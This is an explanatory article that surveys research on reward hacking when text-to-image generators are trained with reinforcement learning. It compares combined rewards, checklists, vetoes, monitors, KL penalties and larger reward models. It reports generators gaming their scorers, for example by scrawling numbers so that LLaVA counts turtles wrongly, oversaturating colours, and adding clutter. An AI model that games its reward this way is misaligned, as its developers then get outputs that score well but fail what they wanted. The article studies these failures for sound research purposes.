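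A question-answering model can check each detail separately. For the prompt asking for two red apples on a blue plate, a language model could write four questions: Are there apples? Are there two? Are they red? Are they on a blue plate? The picture would pass only the first question. Black and colleagues suggested this kind of reward in 2023 but did not test it. The reward would miss any detail that no question covers, and the question-answering model could give wrong answers.

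### The effect of training on each scorer

*CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared generators trained on three of these scorers. Other researchers had trained the generators from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using a method called Flow-GRPO. GenEval uses a detector to test whether pictures contain the right objects in the right arrangement.

| Trained on | GenEval | Text reading | CLIP | Aesthetic score | PickScore |
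|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.284 | 5.38 | 22.37 |
| GenEval | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.294 | 5.33 | 22.53 |
| Text reading | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.290 | 5.31 | 22.45 |
| PickScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.280 | 5.91 | 23.47 |

Training on each reward raised that reward's own score the most. Rewarding written words hardly improved the objects, so training on a narrow scorer doesn't necessarily make a generator better at following prompts in general. Training on PickScore improved objects, text and looks, though the CLIP score fell slightly. The two narrow scorers slightly lowered the aesthetic score, whereas a reward that measures only looks raises it.

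*CANDOR* also proposes a reward that needs no outside scorer. The method adds noise to a finished picture and measures the generator's error in predicting that noise, first without the prompt and then with it. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the first error to the second. If the error falls from 0.20 to 0.16, the reward is ln(0.20 / 0.16), or 0.22. A more complicated picture might have errors of 0.40 and 0.32, which give the same reward. A picture unrelated to the prompt would score about zero.

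An earlier reward used only the denoising error with the prompt, and it mostly favoured simple pictures because they are easier to denoise. The ratio avoids this, but it ranked the better of two pictures higher in only 60% of pairs on GenEval and 63% on text. Training on it raised GenEval from 0.69 to 0.71 and text reading from 0.63 to 0.70, far less than training on those tests directly did.

### Animals riding bicycles

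Black and colleagues tested a different reward based on LLaVA, a vision-language model, which can take both pictures and text as input. They asked LLaVA what was happening in each picture, then compared its description with the prompt. The reward was a similarity measure called BERTScore recall, which matches each word in the prompt to the word in the description with the closest meaning, so "bicycle" can count for "bike".

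Recall measures how much of the prompt appears in LLaVA's description of the image. For the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", a description that mentions only a swimming dolphin scores poorly because the bike is missing. Adding a palm tree to the image barely lowers the score, because the tree doesn't contradict anything in the prompt. The reward also can't reflect anything that LLaVA leaves out of its description, such as a small detail in the background.

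Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 with DDPO on this reward alone. Each prompt paired one of the 45 animals from the aesthetic experiment with riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. The pictures became much more faithful to the prompts. BERTScore rose less sharply, but small changes in it can correspond to large differences in how relevant a picture is.

Before training, the generator never produced a matching picture for some prompts, including a dolphin riding a bike. Training on that prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, because there would have been no successful picture to reinforce. The dolphin pictures improved because the generator also trained on prompts for other animals riding bikes, and what it learned carried over. The improvement also extended to new animals and new activities, such as a duck taking an exam.

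Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although nobody had directly rewarded that style. Black and colleagues suggest two explanations. Animals doing human activities probably appear more often in illustrations than in photographs, so the generator may have learned from its original data to draw them that way. Or LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, in which case cartoons would have earned higher rewards.

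Training on photographs of people riding bikes could help separate these explanations. If those pictures also turned into cartoons, the likelier cause would be LLaVA's tendency to score cartoons higher. Either way, a reward for following the prompt doesn't measure style. Adding the aesthetic predictor, which scores looks and ignores the subject, wouldn't necessarily correct this, since training with it had already turned realistic animals into drawings.

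### Adding scores with different scales

The simplest combined reward is a *weighted sum*, in which developers multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. The weights matter even when developers care equally about every score. If the aesthetic scores of a group of pictures differ by 0.4 and the CLIP scores by 0.04, adding them without weights gives the aesthetic score ten times as much influence on the reward. The 20 in Promptist's formula corrects for this difference in scale.

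A threshold reduces the need to decide how much extra alignment is worth. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested an extreme version in which a picture got 1 point if its score was above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. The generator could still learn from this reward. But when all the pictures for a prompt pass, or all fail, their rewards are identical and the generator learns nothing from comparing them.

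A threshold also doesn't transfer reliably between experiments. DanceGRPO used a CLIP threshold of 0.39, while Promptist used 0.28. In DanceGRPO's tests, Stable Diffusion v1.4 averaged 0.363 before training, but in Promptist's it averaged 0.28, probably because the prompts and versions of CLIP were different. Most pictures in DanceGRPO's tests would already have passed Promptist's threshold.

DanceGRPO's main approach is to *normalise* each score within a group of pictures made from the same prompt, much as DDPO does with a single score, and then add the normalised scores together. The table shows this calculation for pictures A, B and C.

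| Picture | Normalised looks | Normalised c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.25 | 1.03 | −0.22 |
| B | 1.19 | −1.35 | −0.16 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

Picture C wins again, but nobody had to choose a weight, because the spread of scores in the group determines how much similarity is worth. Here 0.01 of similarity is worth about 0.13 aesthetic points, compared with 0.2 in Promptist's formula. This can cause trouble when all the pictures match the prompt almost equally well, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation makes small differences count as much as large ones, even if they are mostly errors in the scorer. Normalising also removes the flat part of Promptist's term, so a closer match always earns more.

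### When the extra term helped

Xue and colleagues trained two generators, Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the newer, stronger FLUX, first on HPS alone and then on HPS and CLIP together.

| Generator | Reward | HPS | CLIP | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | None | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.421 |
| | HPS | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| | HPS and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.522 |
| FLUX | None | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.659 |
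| | HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.561 |
| | HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.687 |

The clearest evidence for adding a prompt-alignment term comes from FLUX. Training on HPS alone made FLUX worse at following prompts, even though HPS takes the prompt as input. With CLIP added to the reward, FLUX followed prompts better than it had before training. The improvement in GenEval is more convincing than the improvement in CLIP because GenEval was not part of the reward. HPS improved less than when it was the only reward. Xue and colleagues also report that pictures from the model trained on HPS alone looked unnatural and "oily", and that adding CLIP made them more realistic.

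The term was less necessary for Stable Diffusion v1.4 than for FLUX. HPS alone improved its CLIP and GenEval scores, and adding CLIP to the reward left GenEval almost unchanged. One possible reason is that the weaker generator had more room to improve both looks and alignment, while FLUX was closer to the point where improving one worsens the other. But two generators are too few to establish this, and the paper gives one figure for each model without showing how much results vary between training runs.

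### Taking turns

Some scorers work only on certain prompts. An object detector, for example, is of little use for the prompt "loneliness". Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues therefore used a separate set of prompts for each of three rewards and updated the generator on each in turn. The rewards were ImageReward, the object detector and a measure of how evenly pictures of people covered four skin tones, for which lower is better.

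| Trained on | ImageReward | Object detection | Skin-tone imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Object detection | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin-tone balance | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three in turn | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training on ImageReward alone made the skin tones less varied, and training on skin tones alone lowered the other two scores. Training on all three rewards improved every score. The paper says this joint model kept over 80% of the performance of the models trained on a single reward, but that figure compares final scores, and much of each score was already there before training. The joint model achieved 84% of the single-reward model's improvement on ImageReward, 66% on object detection and 77% on skin tones.

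Alternating between the rewards during training doesn't entirely remove the need to weight them, because each reward's influence still depends on how many prompts and updates it gets and how large those updates are.

### A separate target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues object to giving every prompt the same target reward, because the attainable reward differs by prompt. A bowl of plain rice may never look as impressive as a castle at sunset. If both have the same target score, the generator can reach it for the rice only by adding decoration or changing the subject. As evidence, they made 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores differed between prompts.

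The argument needs qualifying because the shared target in the criticised loss is a constant minus the weighted rewards, and changing the constant doesn't change the direction of training. The practical problem is that training has no stopping point, so it keeps pushing for a higher score after a prompt has reached the best one possible without reward hacking.

The method sets a target for each prompt using *Pareto dominance*. One picture dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. None of the pictures A, B and C dominates another, so they form a *Pareto front*. Both A and C would dominate a fourth picture with an aesthetic score of 5.4 and a similarity of 0.26.

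Before training, Ba and colleagues generate 50 pictures per prompt and find the front. Training then moves the scores of dominated pictures towards it using *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for matching two sets of points as closely as possible overall. Nobody has to choose a single weighting of looks against alignment. However, a front can include a picture as unfaithful as B, so the method doesn't guarantee that every target follows the prompt.

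Ba and colleagues compared the methods by the share of pictures that beat the original generator's on all four of their scorers.

| Method | Better on all four scores |
|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 8.09% |
| Best weighted sum | 13.42% |
| Best single reward | 13.73% |
| Weighted sum with a target for each prompt | 13.66% |
| Full Pareto method | 17.10% |

Giving each prompt its own target made almost no difference to the weighted sum, so most of the full method's advantage must come from its other parts. In a separate test, ten people compared pictures on both looks and faithfulness to the prompt. They preferred the full method's pictures to those from a weighted sum 79.6% of the time, and to those from the best single reward, a preference model called HP, 61.3% of the time.

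The full method also uses GPT-4o to check the pictures for early signs of reward hacking during training. When GPT-4o finds them, the program removes the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier saved version of the generator. The final stage used only the ICT and HP scorers, without HPS or CLIP.

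## How the combined reward is exploited in its turn

A prompt-alignment term is also a proxy reward, so a generator can exploit it just as it can an aesthetic predictor. In 2023, Black and colleagues used their LLaVA reward to train a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals, and LLaVA scored this as a match. One picture showed eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas".

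Researchers call this a *typographic attack*, in which writing in a picture misleads a model about what the picture shows. The reward compared the prompt with LLaVA's description, so the picture only had to make LLaVA mention the right number. Scrawling a number is probably easier to learn than drawing exactly six turtles, and Wang and colleagues expect training to favour the easiest way to get a high score.

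Developers could use a program that reads text in pictures to subtract points for writing that nobody requested. But that program would be another scorer with its own errors. For example, it might penalise a street scene for its shop signs.

Preference models that take the prompt as input have a similar problem. In the ImageReward run, the aesthetic score fell noticeably for "four wolves in the park", though not for the prompts for a green rabbit, a dog and a cat, or a dog on the moon. The pictures were still good after 20,000 had been scored, and Black and colleagues did not consider the over-optimisation severe.

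### What CLIP lets through

CLIP often fails to register word order, as well as counts and positions. In training, it only had to distinguish a picture's own caption from the captions of other pictures. Usually those captions named different things, so recognising the things was enough. A caption about a dog chasing a cat rarely appeared alongside one about a cat chasing a dog, and CLIP gives the two similar embeddings.

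Suppose the prompt is "a dog chasing a cat" and the reward is the aesthetic score plus Promptist's alignment term, 20*c* − 5.6, capped at zero.

| Picture | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity (c) | Alignment term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog chasing a cat | 5.8 | 0.29 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Cat chasing a dog | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Dog alone | 6.6 | 0.23 | −1.0 | 5.6 |

Without the alignment term, the picture of the dog alone would have had the highest reward, because it looks best. The term prevents that, but the picture with the animals swapped gets the highest total. Giving the term more weight wouldn't help, because CLIP scores the first two pictures equally. Whenever the alignment scorer rates two pictures the same, the rest of the reward determines which one ranks higher.

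Training on CLIP can also make pictures look worse. When Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP alone for 400 steps, its CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while its scores from two preference models, HPS and HP, fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. ICT, which they also use to measure alignment, rose by 6.2%, so the pictures probably matched their prompts better but became less attractive. With too much training on CLIP, pictures became blurred and their textures pixelated.

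### Four rewards with the same distortions

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on one generator, Janus-Pro: the preference model HPS, an object detector, a vision-language model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge prompt match, and HPS plus the detector. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but they plotted only the first 1,200 of the run with HPS alone because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards.

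| Reward | What improved | What got worse | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS and aesthetic scores | Objects and prompt match | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours |
| Detector | Detector score | HPS, aesthetic and image-quality scores | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| Fine-tuned alignment model | Its own score | HPS, aesthetic and image-quality scores | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
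| HPS and detector | Both scores, more moderately | Realism of colour | Still oversaturated |

Hong and colleagues also tracked three scorers that none of the runs trained on: PickScore, VQAScore (which measures prompt match) and UnifiedReward (which measures both quality and prompt match). None of their scores rose consistently under any reward. If the generator had improved overall, at least one should have risen.

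Each of the four rewards also led to distorted objects, including tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body that merged into a bear's head. A detector can recognise a bent racket as a racket, and HPS can score it highly for its colours, so neither reward does much to correct its shape.

The pictures alone don't prove that reward training caused the distortions, because Janus-Pro may have drawn bent rackets before training too. Hong and colleagues tested versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a benchmark called WISE. All four rewards raised the smaller model's realism score. The larger model scored 0.547 before reward training. Its score fell to 0.475 with HPS and 0.517 with the detector, but rose to 0.580 with the fine-tuned alignment model and 0.570 with HPS plus the detector. So reward training didn't always make the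 pictures less realistic overall, though distortions remained under every reward.

### Testing the scorers on 202 pairs

To test whether the scorers could detect distortions, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but people had labelled one as distorted and the other as undistorted. A scorer received 1 point for scoring the undistorted picture higher and half a point for a tie, so guessing would average 0.50.

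| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Distorted picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned alignment model | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS did no better than guessing, within the margin of error for 202 pairs. The aesthetic predictor did worse than guessing, so training on it could favour distorted pictures. The detector was right in 46 of the 59 pairs where it gave the two pictures different scores, but it gave them the same score in the other 71% of pairs.

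One of the pairs, for the prompt "rubber sole shoes and a wooden chair", shows why adding the detector to HPS didn't remove the distortions.

| Picture | HPS | Detector | Fine-tuned alignment model | ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.329 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Distorted | 0.336 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.27 |

The detector and the alignment model give both pictures the same score, so the ranking depends on HPS, which scores the distorted one slightly higher. Any positive weights on these three scorers would produce the same ranking. Hong and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but the detector's many ties suggest that it is common.

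### A scorer for distortions

The best scorer in the test, ArtifactReward, was Hong and colleagues' own. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, to answer whether a picture contains unrealistic distortions. The reward is the probability of the answer "no". Hong and colleagues left the model unchanged and used about 200 labelled pictures to improve the wording of the question automatically. The final version includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. They don't say whether those pictures were separate from the 202 test pairs. If some were in both, 0.80 is too high an estimate.

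They then added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards and to T2I-R1, an existing training method that combined four scorers. The table gives the overall WISE scores.

| Reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | | 0.469 | |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Detector | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| Fine-tuned alignment model | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
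| HPS and detector | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
| T2I-R1 (four scorers) | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.516 | 0.535 |

Combining HPS with the detector produced higher scores than using either alone, for both sizes of generator. With the larger generator, HPS alone lowered the score, while the combination raised it substantially. But T2I-R1, which uses four scorers, did only slightly better than this two-scorer combination on the smaller generator and no better on the larger one.

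WISE can rise while distortions remain because consistency with the meaning of the prompt counts for 70% of the total, realism for 20% and looks for only 10%. For example, one prompt asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival, meaning mooncakes, and a picture of badly shaped mooncakes could still earn most of the points. About four fifths of the smaller model's gain from adding the detector to HPS came from consistency.

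ArtifactReward mainly improved realism. When Hong and colleagues added it to HPS and the detector on the smaller generator, realism rose from 0.481 to 0.577, but the score for looks fell from 0.596 to 0.521. They attribute such losses to less exaggerated colour, which may be an improvement. ArtifactReward usually helped on a second benchmark too, but it made no difference to the larger generator trained on HPS and the detector.

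These benchmarks also use models as judges. WISE uses GPT-4o, and the second uses two fine-tuned language models. People labelled the pairs in the distortion test, but Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators. GPT-4o could share some of Qwen2.5-VL's mistakes, in which case the generator could exploit ArtifactReward without lowering its WISE score.

### What people's ratings add

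Human ratings confirm that training an image generator on one score can make its pictures worse in other ways. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare the original Stable Diffusion 3 with versions trained with Flow-GRPO. People found pictures from the version trained on PickScore more attractive but lower in quality. The version trained on a program that reads text followed prompts better, but people rated both the looks and the quality of its pictures lower. *GARDO* (2025) also reports that Flow-GRPO exploited a text-reading reward and lowered image quality.

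These tests used one reward at a time. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested combined rewards with human voters. They work at Arena, which runs a website where people see two pictures from unnamed models and vote for the better one. They trained a preference model on about 5 million of these votes, then used it to train FLUX.2-dev, a large open generator.

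With the preference model alone, the reward kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then fell. Ban and colleagues therefore added a checklist for each prompt, with an average of 18 yes-or-no questions about what the picture should show. This improved the results, but the generator exploited the combined reward by adding objects that made the requested ones easier to recognise. For example, when a prompt asked for children's toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

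They next added a second checklist, which penalised unwanted extras. When they applied it to every prompt, it removed some of the clutter but also flattened backgrounds that should have had detail. They then limited it to prompts that a language model had classified as strict. A prompt for a country road in an Impressionist style, for example, is not strict, because it leaves the generator free to add flowers.

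Finally, the researchers examined 205 of the trained generator's failed pictures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text, and it turned illustrations into photographs even when the prompt asked for a storybook style. The researchers built a detector for each exploit.

The table shows how often two language models preferred the trained generator's picture to the original's.

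| Reward | Judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| With the first checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| With the second checklist on all prompts | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| With the second checklist on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.2% |
| With detectors as an added term | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| With detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |

The first checklist made the clearest difference. Restricting the second helped much less by GPT-5.4's scores than by Gemini's, although both sets of scores showed a large benefit when PickScore replaced the researchers' own preference model. The Gemini figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each reward, Ban and colleagues report the one of five saved versions that Gemini scored highest on the same 1,000 prompts.

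Adding the detectors as another reward term made the generator much worse, because a dull picture can earn points for having no garbled writing without doing anything else well. A *veto* can remove the reward for an exploit without creating a new way to score. If a picture has a normalised preference score of 1.2 and a detector finds garbled writing, the veto lowers the score to 0. It leaves negative scores unchanged and gives clean pictures no bonus.

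### Whether adding terms ever ends

In theory, adding terms doesn't make a reward safe, because almost every combined reward is still hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. But a developer may be content with a reward whose errors the generator doesn't learn to exploit before training ends.

Fixing the failures that people have noticed can clearly improve a model. In blind votes on Arena's website, FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 after training with the preference model and both checklists. It reached 1,202 when Ban and colleagues averaged the weights of that version with those of the version that used the veto. The total gain of 69 points means people would choose the new model over the old one about 60% of the time. The second increase is smaller than the margins of error, so the votes are good evidence for the whole method but not for the detectors.

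Arena's votes provided both the training data and the final test. This is reasonable if the aim is to win votes, but neither would reveal a flaw that voters tend to overlook.

Adding the detectors left the overall success rate almost unchanged, but the failures occurred on different prompts. The version without detectors clearly lost to the original generator on 204 of the 1,000 prompts, and the version with them lost on 234. Both versions lost on only 92 of the same prompts, so the second fixed 112 failures and introduced 142. Some failures would change between any two training runs, and Ban and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the detectors may not have caused all the new failures.

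Reward terms that work for one generator may need to be changed for another. When Ban and colleagues applied their method to Ideogram 4, training damaged its ability to write text in pictures, so they added a text-reading reward. They saw no clear exploits of the kind seen with FLUX.2-dev and didn't use the detectors.

Removing a scorer is sometimes better than adding one. In Ba and colleagues' training run, GPT-4o dropped HPS after 200 steps, when pictures became oversaturated and developed vertical stripes. It dropped CLIP after 600 steps, when textures began to degrade. In a separate test on 200 pictures, GPT-4o agreed with human experts about reward hacking 90.5% of the time. This method also depends on recognising the damage, since the researchers first gave GPT-4o examples of what each scorer's failures look like.

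### Larger reward models

Developers can also try to improve one scorer instead of adding more. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters as reward models. Each model receives the prompt, a new picture and a reference picture, and is asked whether the new picture is better. The reward is the probability it gives to "yes". The reference is one of the best of several pictures that the generator made before reward training.

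Wu and colleagues used each reward model to train two generators. People then scored the pictures out of 100 on whether they showed the main elements of their prompts.

| Size of reward model | Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
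| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger reward models produced better prompt alignment, much as larger ones raised the peak in Gao and colleagues' language experiments. The gain was much bigger for Seedream, which belongs to Wu and colleagues' employer, ByteDance. For FLUX.1-dev, more than half of the total gain came from the smallest reward model.

Wu and colleagues also claim to have solved reward hacking, but their evidence is weaker. With small reward models, the rewards became nearly uniform late in training, which they interpret as the generator producing similar high-scoring pictures. With the largest reward model, the rewards still varied widely. This suggests that the generator hadn't settled on one kind of picture, but a generator can also exploit a reward with varied pictures. People rated the images only on how well they matched the prompt,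 so their ratings wouldn't reveal a bent tennis racket or an oversaturated sky.

### Reward models that keep learning

A larger reward model keeps its errors if nobody updates it. Ibarz and colleagues found that in Atari games, updating the reward model with new human comparisons removed exploits that a frozen model allowed. Mao and colleagues applied a similar idea to image generators, but used reference pictures from a different generator, Qwen-Image, instead of human comparisons.

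They first trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore and compared the average scores of its pictures and the reference pictures. If the generator's average was higher, they treated this as a sign of possible reward hacking and retrained part of PickScore to score the reference pictures above the generated ones. Training then continued with the updated scorer. People preferred the looks of the resulting pictures to those from ordinary Flow-GRPO training 70.0% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives the same figure for image quality.)

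A text-reading program follows fixed rules, so Mao and colleagues couldn't retrain it in this way. Instead, they added a second score, which used CLIP to measure how similar the generated picture was to a reference picture. In 85.3% of comparisons, people thought these pictures looked better than pictures from training on text reading alone.

Retraining PickScore corrects an error only if the reference pictures don't share it. If Qwen-Image draws hands badly, the retrained scorer can learn to reward badly drawn hands. The retraining trigger can also miss an exploit that appears in too few pictures to raise the generator's average score above the references'.

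In another version, Mao and colleagues replaced PickScore with DINO, a model that extracts visual features, and trained a small classifier on those features to distinguish reference pictures from generated ones. People preferred the look of the resulting pictures to that of the original generator's 72.4% of the time, and Mao and colleagues report that prompt alignment also improved. But the classifier receives only the picture, so this reward could not detect the mistake if the prompt asked for a bicycle and the generator drew a sunset in Qwen-Image's style.

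## Keeping the generator close to the original model

Before any reward training, Stable Diffusion usually draws a bicycle when the prompt asks for one. Developers can protect this ability without scoring how well images match their prompts, by limiting how far training moves the generator from the original model. They usually do this with a KL penalty, which penalizes the generator more the further it departs from that model. The penalty is easy to calculate for a language model, which gives a probability to every token it writes, but harder for an image generator, because nobody can calculate the exact probability of a finished picture.

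### Charging for each denoising step

In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) instead penalized the generator for diverging from the original model at each denoising step. They proved that the KL divergence between two generators' finished pictures is at most the sum of the divergences at each step, so keeping the sum small also keeps the finished pictures close.

At each step, both generators' next pictures follow bell curves with the same fixed spread, so only the centres can differ:

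KL at one step = (difference between the two predictions)² / (2 × variance)

Suppose the reference model predicts a brightness of 0.50 for one point in the picture, the new generator predicts 0.53, and the standard deviation is 0.10. The divergence is 0.03² / (2 × 0.10²), or 0.045. The program adds up these values over every point and every step. Doubling the difference quadruples the penalty, so large changes are penalized much more heavily than small ones.

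The sum can make the penalty too large. If the new generator brightens a point at one step and darkens it again at the next, the finished picture may look the same, but both changes add to the penalty.

Fan and colleagues tested the penalty by training Stable Diffusion v1.5 on ImageReward with one prompt, "A green colored rabbit". Without the penalty, some pictures had oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. With it, both ImageReward and the aesthetic score were high. In a larger run on 183 prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58 and the aesthetic score stayed about the same. They compared that run only with the original generator, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

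### When the reward ignores the prompt

The penalty can preserve prompt alignment even when nothing in the reward measures it. The generator that drew similar pictures for every animal in *PRDP* had no KL penalty, but the paper's own training method has one built in. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. For two pictures *a* and *b* made from the same prompt, the rescaling factor Z cancels:

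ln(π\*(a) / π₀(a)) − ln(π\*(b) / π₀(b)) = (r(a) − r(b)) / β

Training adjusts the generator until the left side matches the right for the pairs of pictures it makes. (The program uses the probabilities of whole denoising sequences instead of finished pictures.)

With the aesthetic predictor as the only reward and β at 0.1, the generator still ignored its prompts. With β at 10, the aesthetic score rose well above the original model's, and the paper reports no loss of prompt alignment, measured by HPSv2 and PickScore. The test used the same 45 animal names as training, so it shows that the generator kept drawing the right animal, but not whether it could still draw four of them or put one to the left of another.

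The weight of 10 is also specific to this program. In the formula, if one picture scored a point higher than another, a weight of 10 would raise its likelihood relative to the other by a factor of only about 1.1, which is too little to change much. But the paper's code averages the penalty over the 50 denoising steps instead of adding it up, so a weight of 10 acts like 0.2 and the factor is about 150. Developers therefore can't copy a penalty weight from one paper to another without checking how each program calculates the penalty.

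### Scaling down what the generator learned

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which uses more information than reinforcement learning does. If a neural network computes the reward, a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. DRaFT traces this back through the denoising steps to work out how to adjust the generator. It raised the aesthetic score over 200 times faster than DDPO. Tracing back through only the last step worked better than tracing through all 50, probably because the calculated adjustments became extremely large over many steps.

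DRaFT keeps the original network's weights fixed and uses *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) to learn a separate set of changes to add to them. This makes it easy to weaken the effect of training afterwards by adding only a fraction of each change. If an original weight is 0.80 and the learned change is +0.10, adding the full change gives 0.90 and adding half gives 0.85.

Clark and colleagues compared this scaling with early stopping and a KL penalty. They trained generators on HPSv2 and used PickScore to check whether the improvement carried over to a different scorer. Scaling down the changes worked best. It also lets developers try many strengths after one training run, whereas each new penalty weight needs another run.

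The comparison was somewhat unfair to the KL penalty because Clark and colleagues calculated it only at the last denoising step. DPOK applies the penalty at every step, including the early ones that determine a picture's overall layout. PickScore and HPSv2 are also similar preference models, so the test might not reveal flaws they share.

### Whether gradients make hacking easier

Some researchers argue that methods like DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. The argument is plausible because these methods use the scorer's internal calculations, as attackers often do when making adversarial examples. Clark and colleagues used DRaFT to fool an image classifier by training a generator to draw animals such as mice that the classifier would label as cats. The animals kept roughly their own shapes but gained cat-like textures, which exploited the classifier's reliance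 on texture.

This shows that gradient methods can exploit a scorer's weaknesses, but reinforcement learning does too, as in the misspelt turtles and the file-size experiments. A fair test would compare the methods at the same reward. When Zhang and colleagues did this with DDPO and the gradient method AlignProp, each method's pictures had become alike in style. Lee and colleagues' results for DDPO and DRaFT varied too much between runs to settle the question.

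There is good evidence that gradient methods reach high rewards after scoring fewer pictures, which leaves developers less time to notice a problem. The evidence is weak on whether these methods do more damage than others by the time they reach the same reward.

### Comparing pictures within a group

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use *flow matching*. At each step, the network predicts the direction in which to move the noisy picture. The program normally adds no fresh noise, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same picture. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which learns by trying different actions.

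*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding noise at each step and correcting the direction of movement to compensate. In theory, this leaves the overall range of pictures unchanged. The paper also used 10 steps to generate each training picture, instead of the 40 used in testing. The training pictures looked worse, but the generator could still learn from which ones scored higher, and training was over four times faster.

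For each prompt, the generator makes a group of 24 pictures, and the program normalises their rewards within the group, as DanceGRPO does. If six pictures get 1 point and 18 get nothing, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The six successful pictures then have a normalised reward of about +1.7, which makes them more likely, and the others have about −0.6.

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards: GenEval, text reading and PickScore. For counting, the GenEval reward is 1 minus the ratio of the error to the requested number, so three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75.

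The table shows each generator's score on its own task, followed by three checks on a separate set of prompts. DeQA is a model for detecting distortions and damaged textures.

| Trained on | KL penalty | Own task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | | | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
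| Text reading | No | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text reading | Yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The original generator scored 0.63 on GenEval, 0.59 on text reading and 21.72 on PickScore, so all the runs improved a lot at their own tasks. The improvement on GenEval also carried over to new cases. On 20 kinds of object left out of training, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A generator trained to draw two to four objects drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%.

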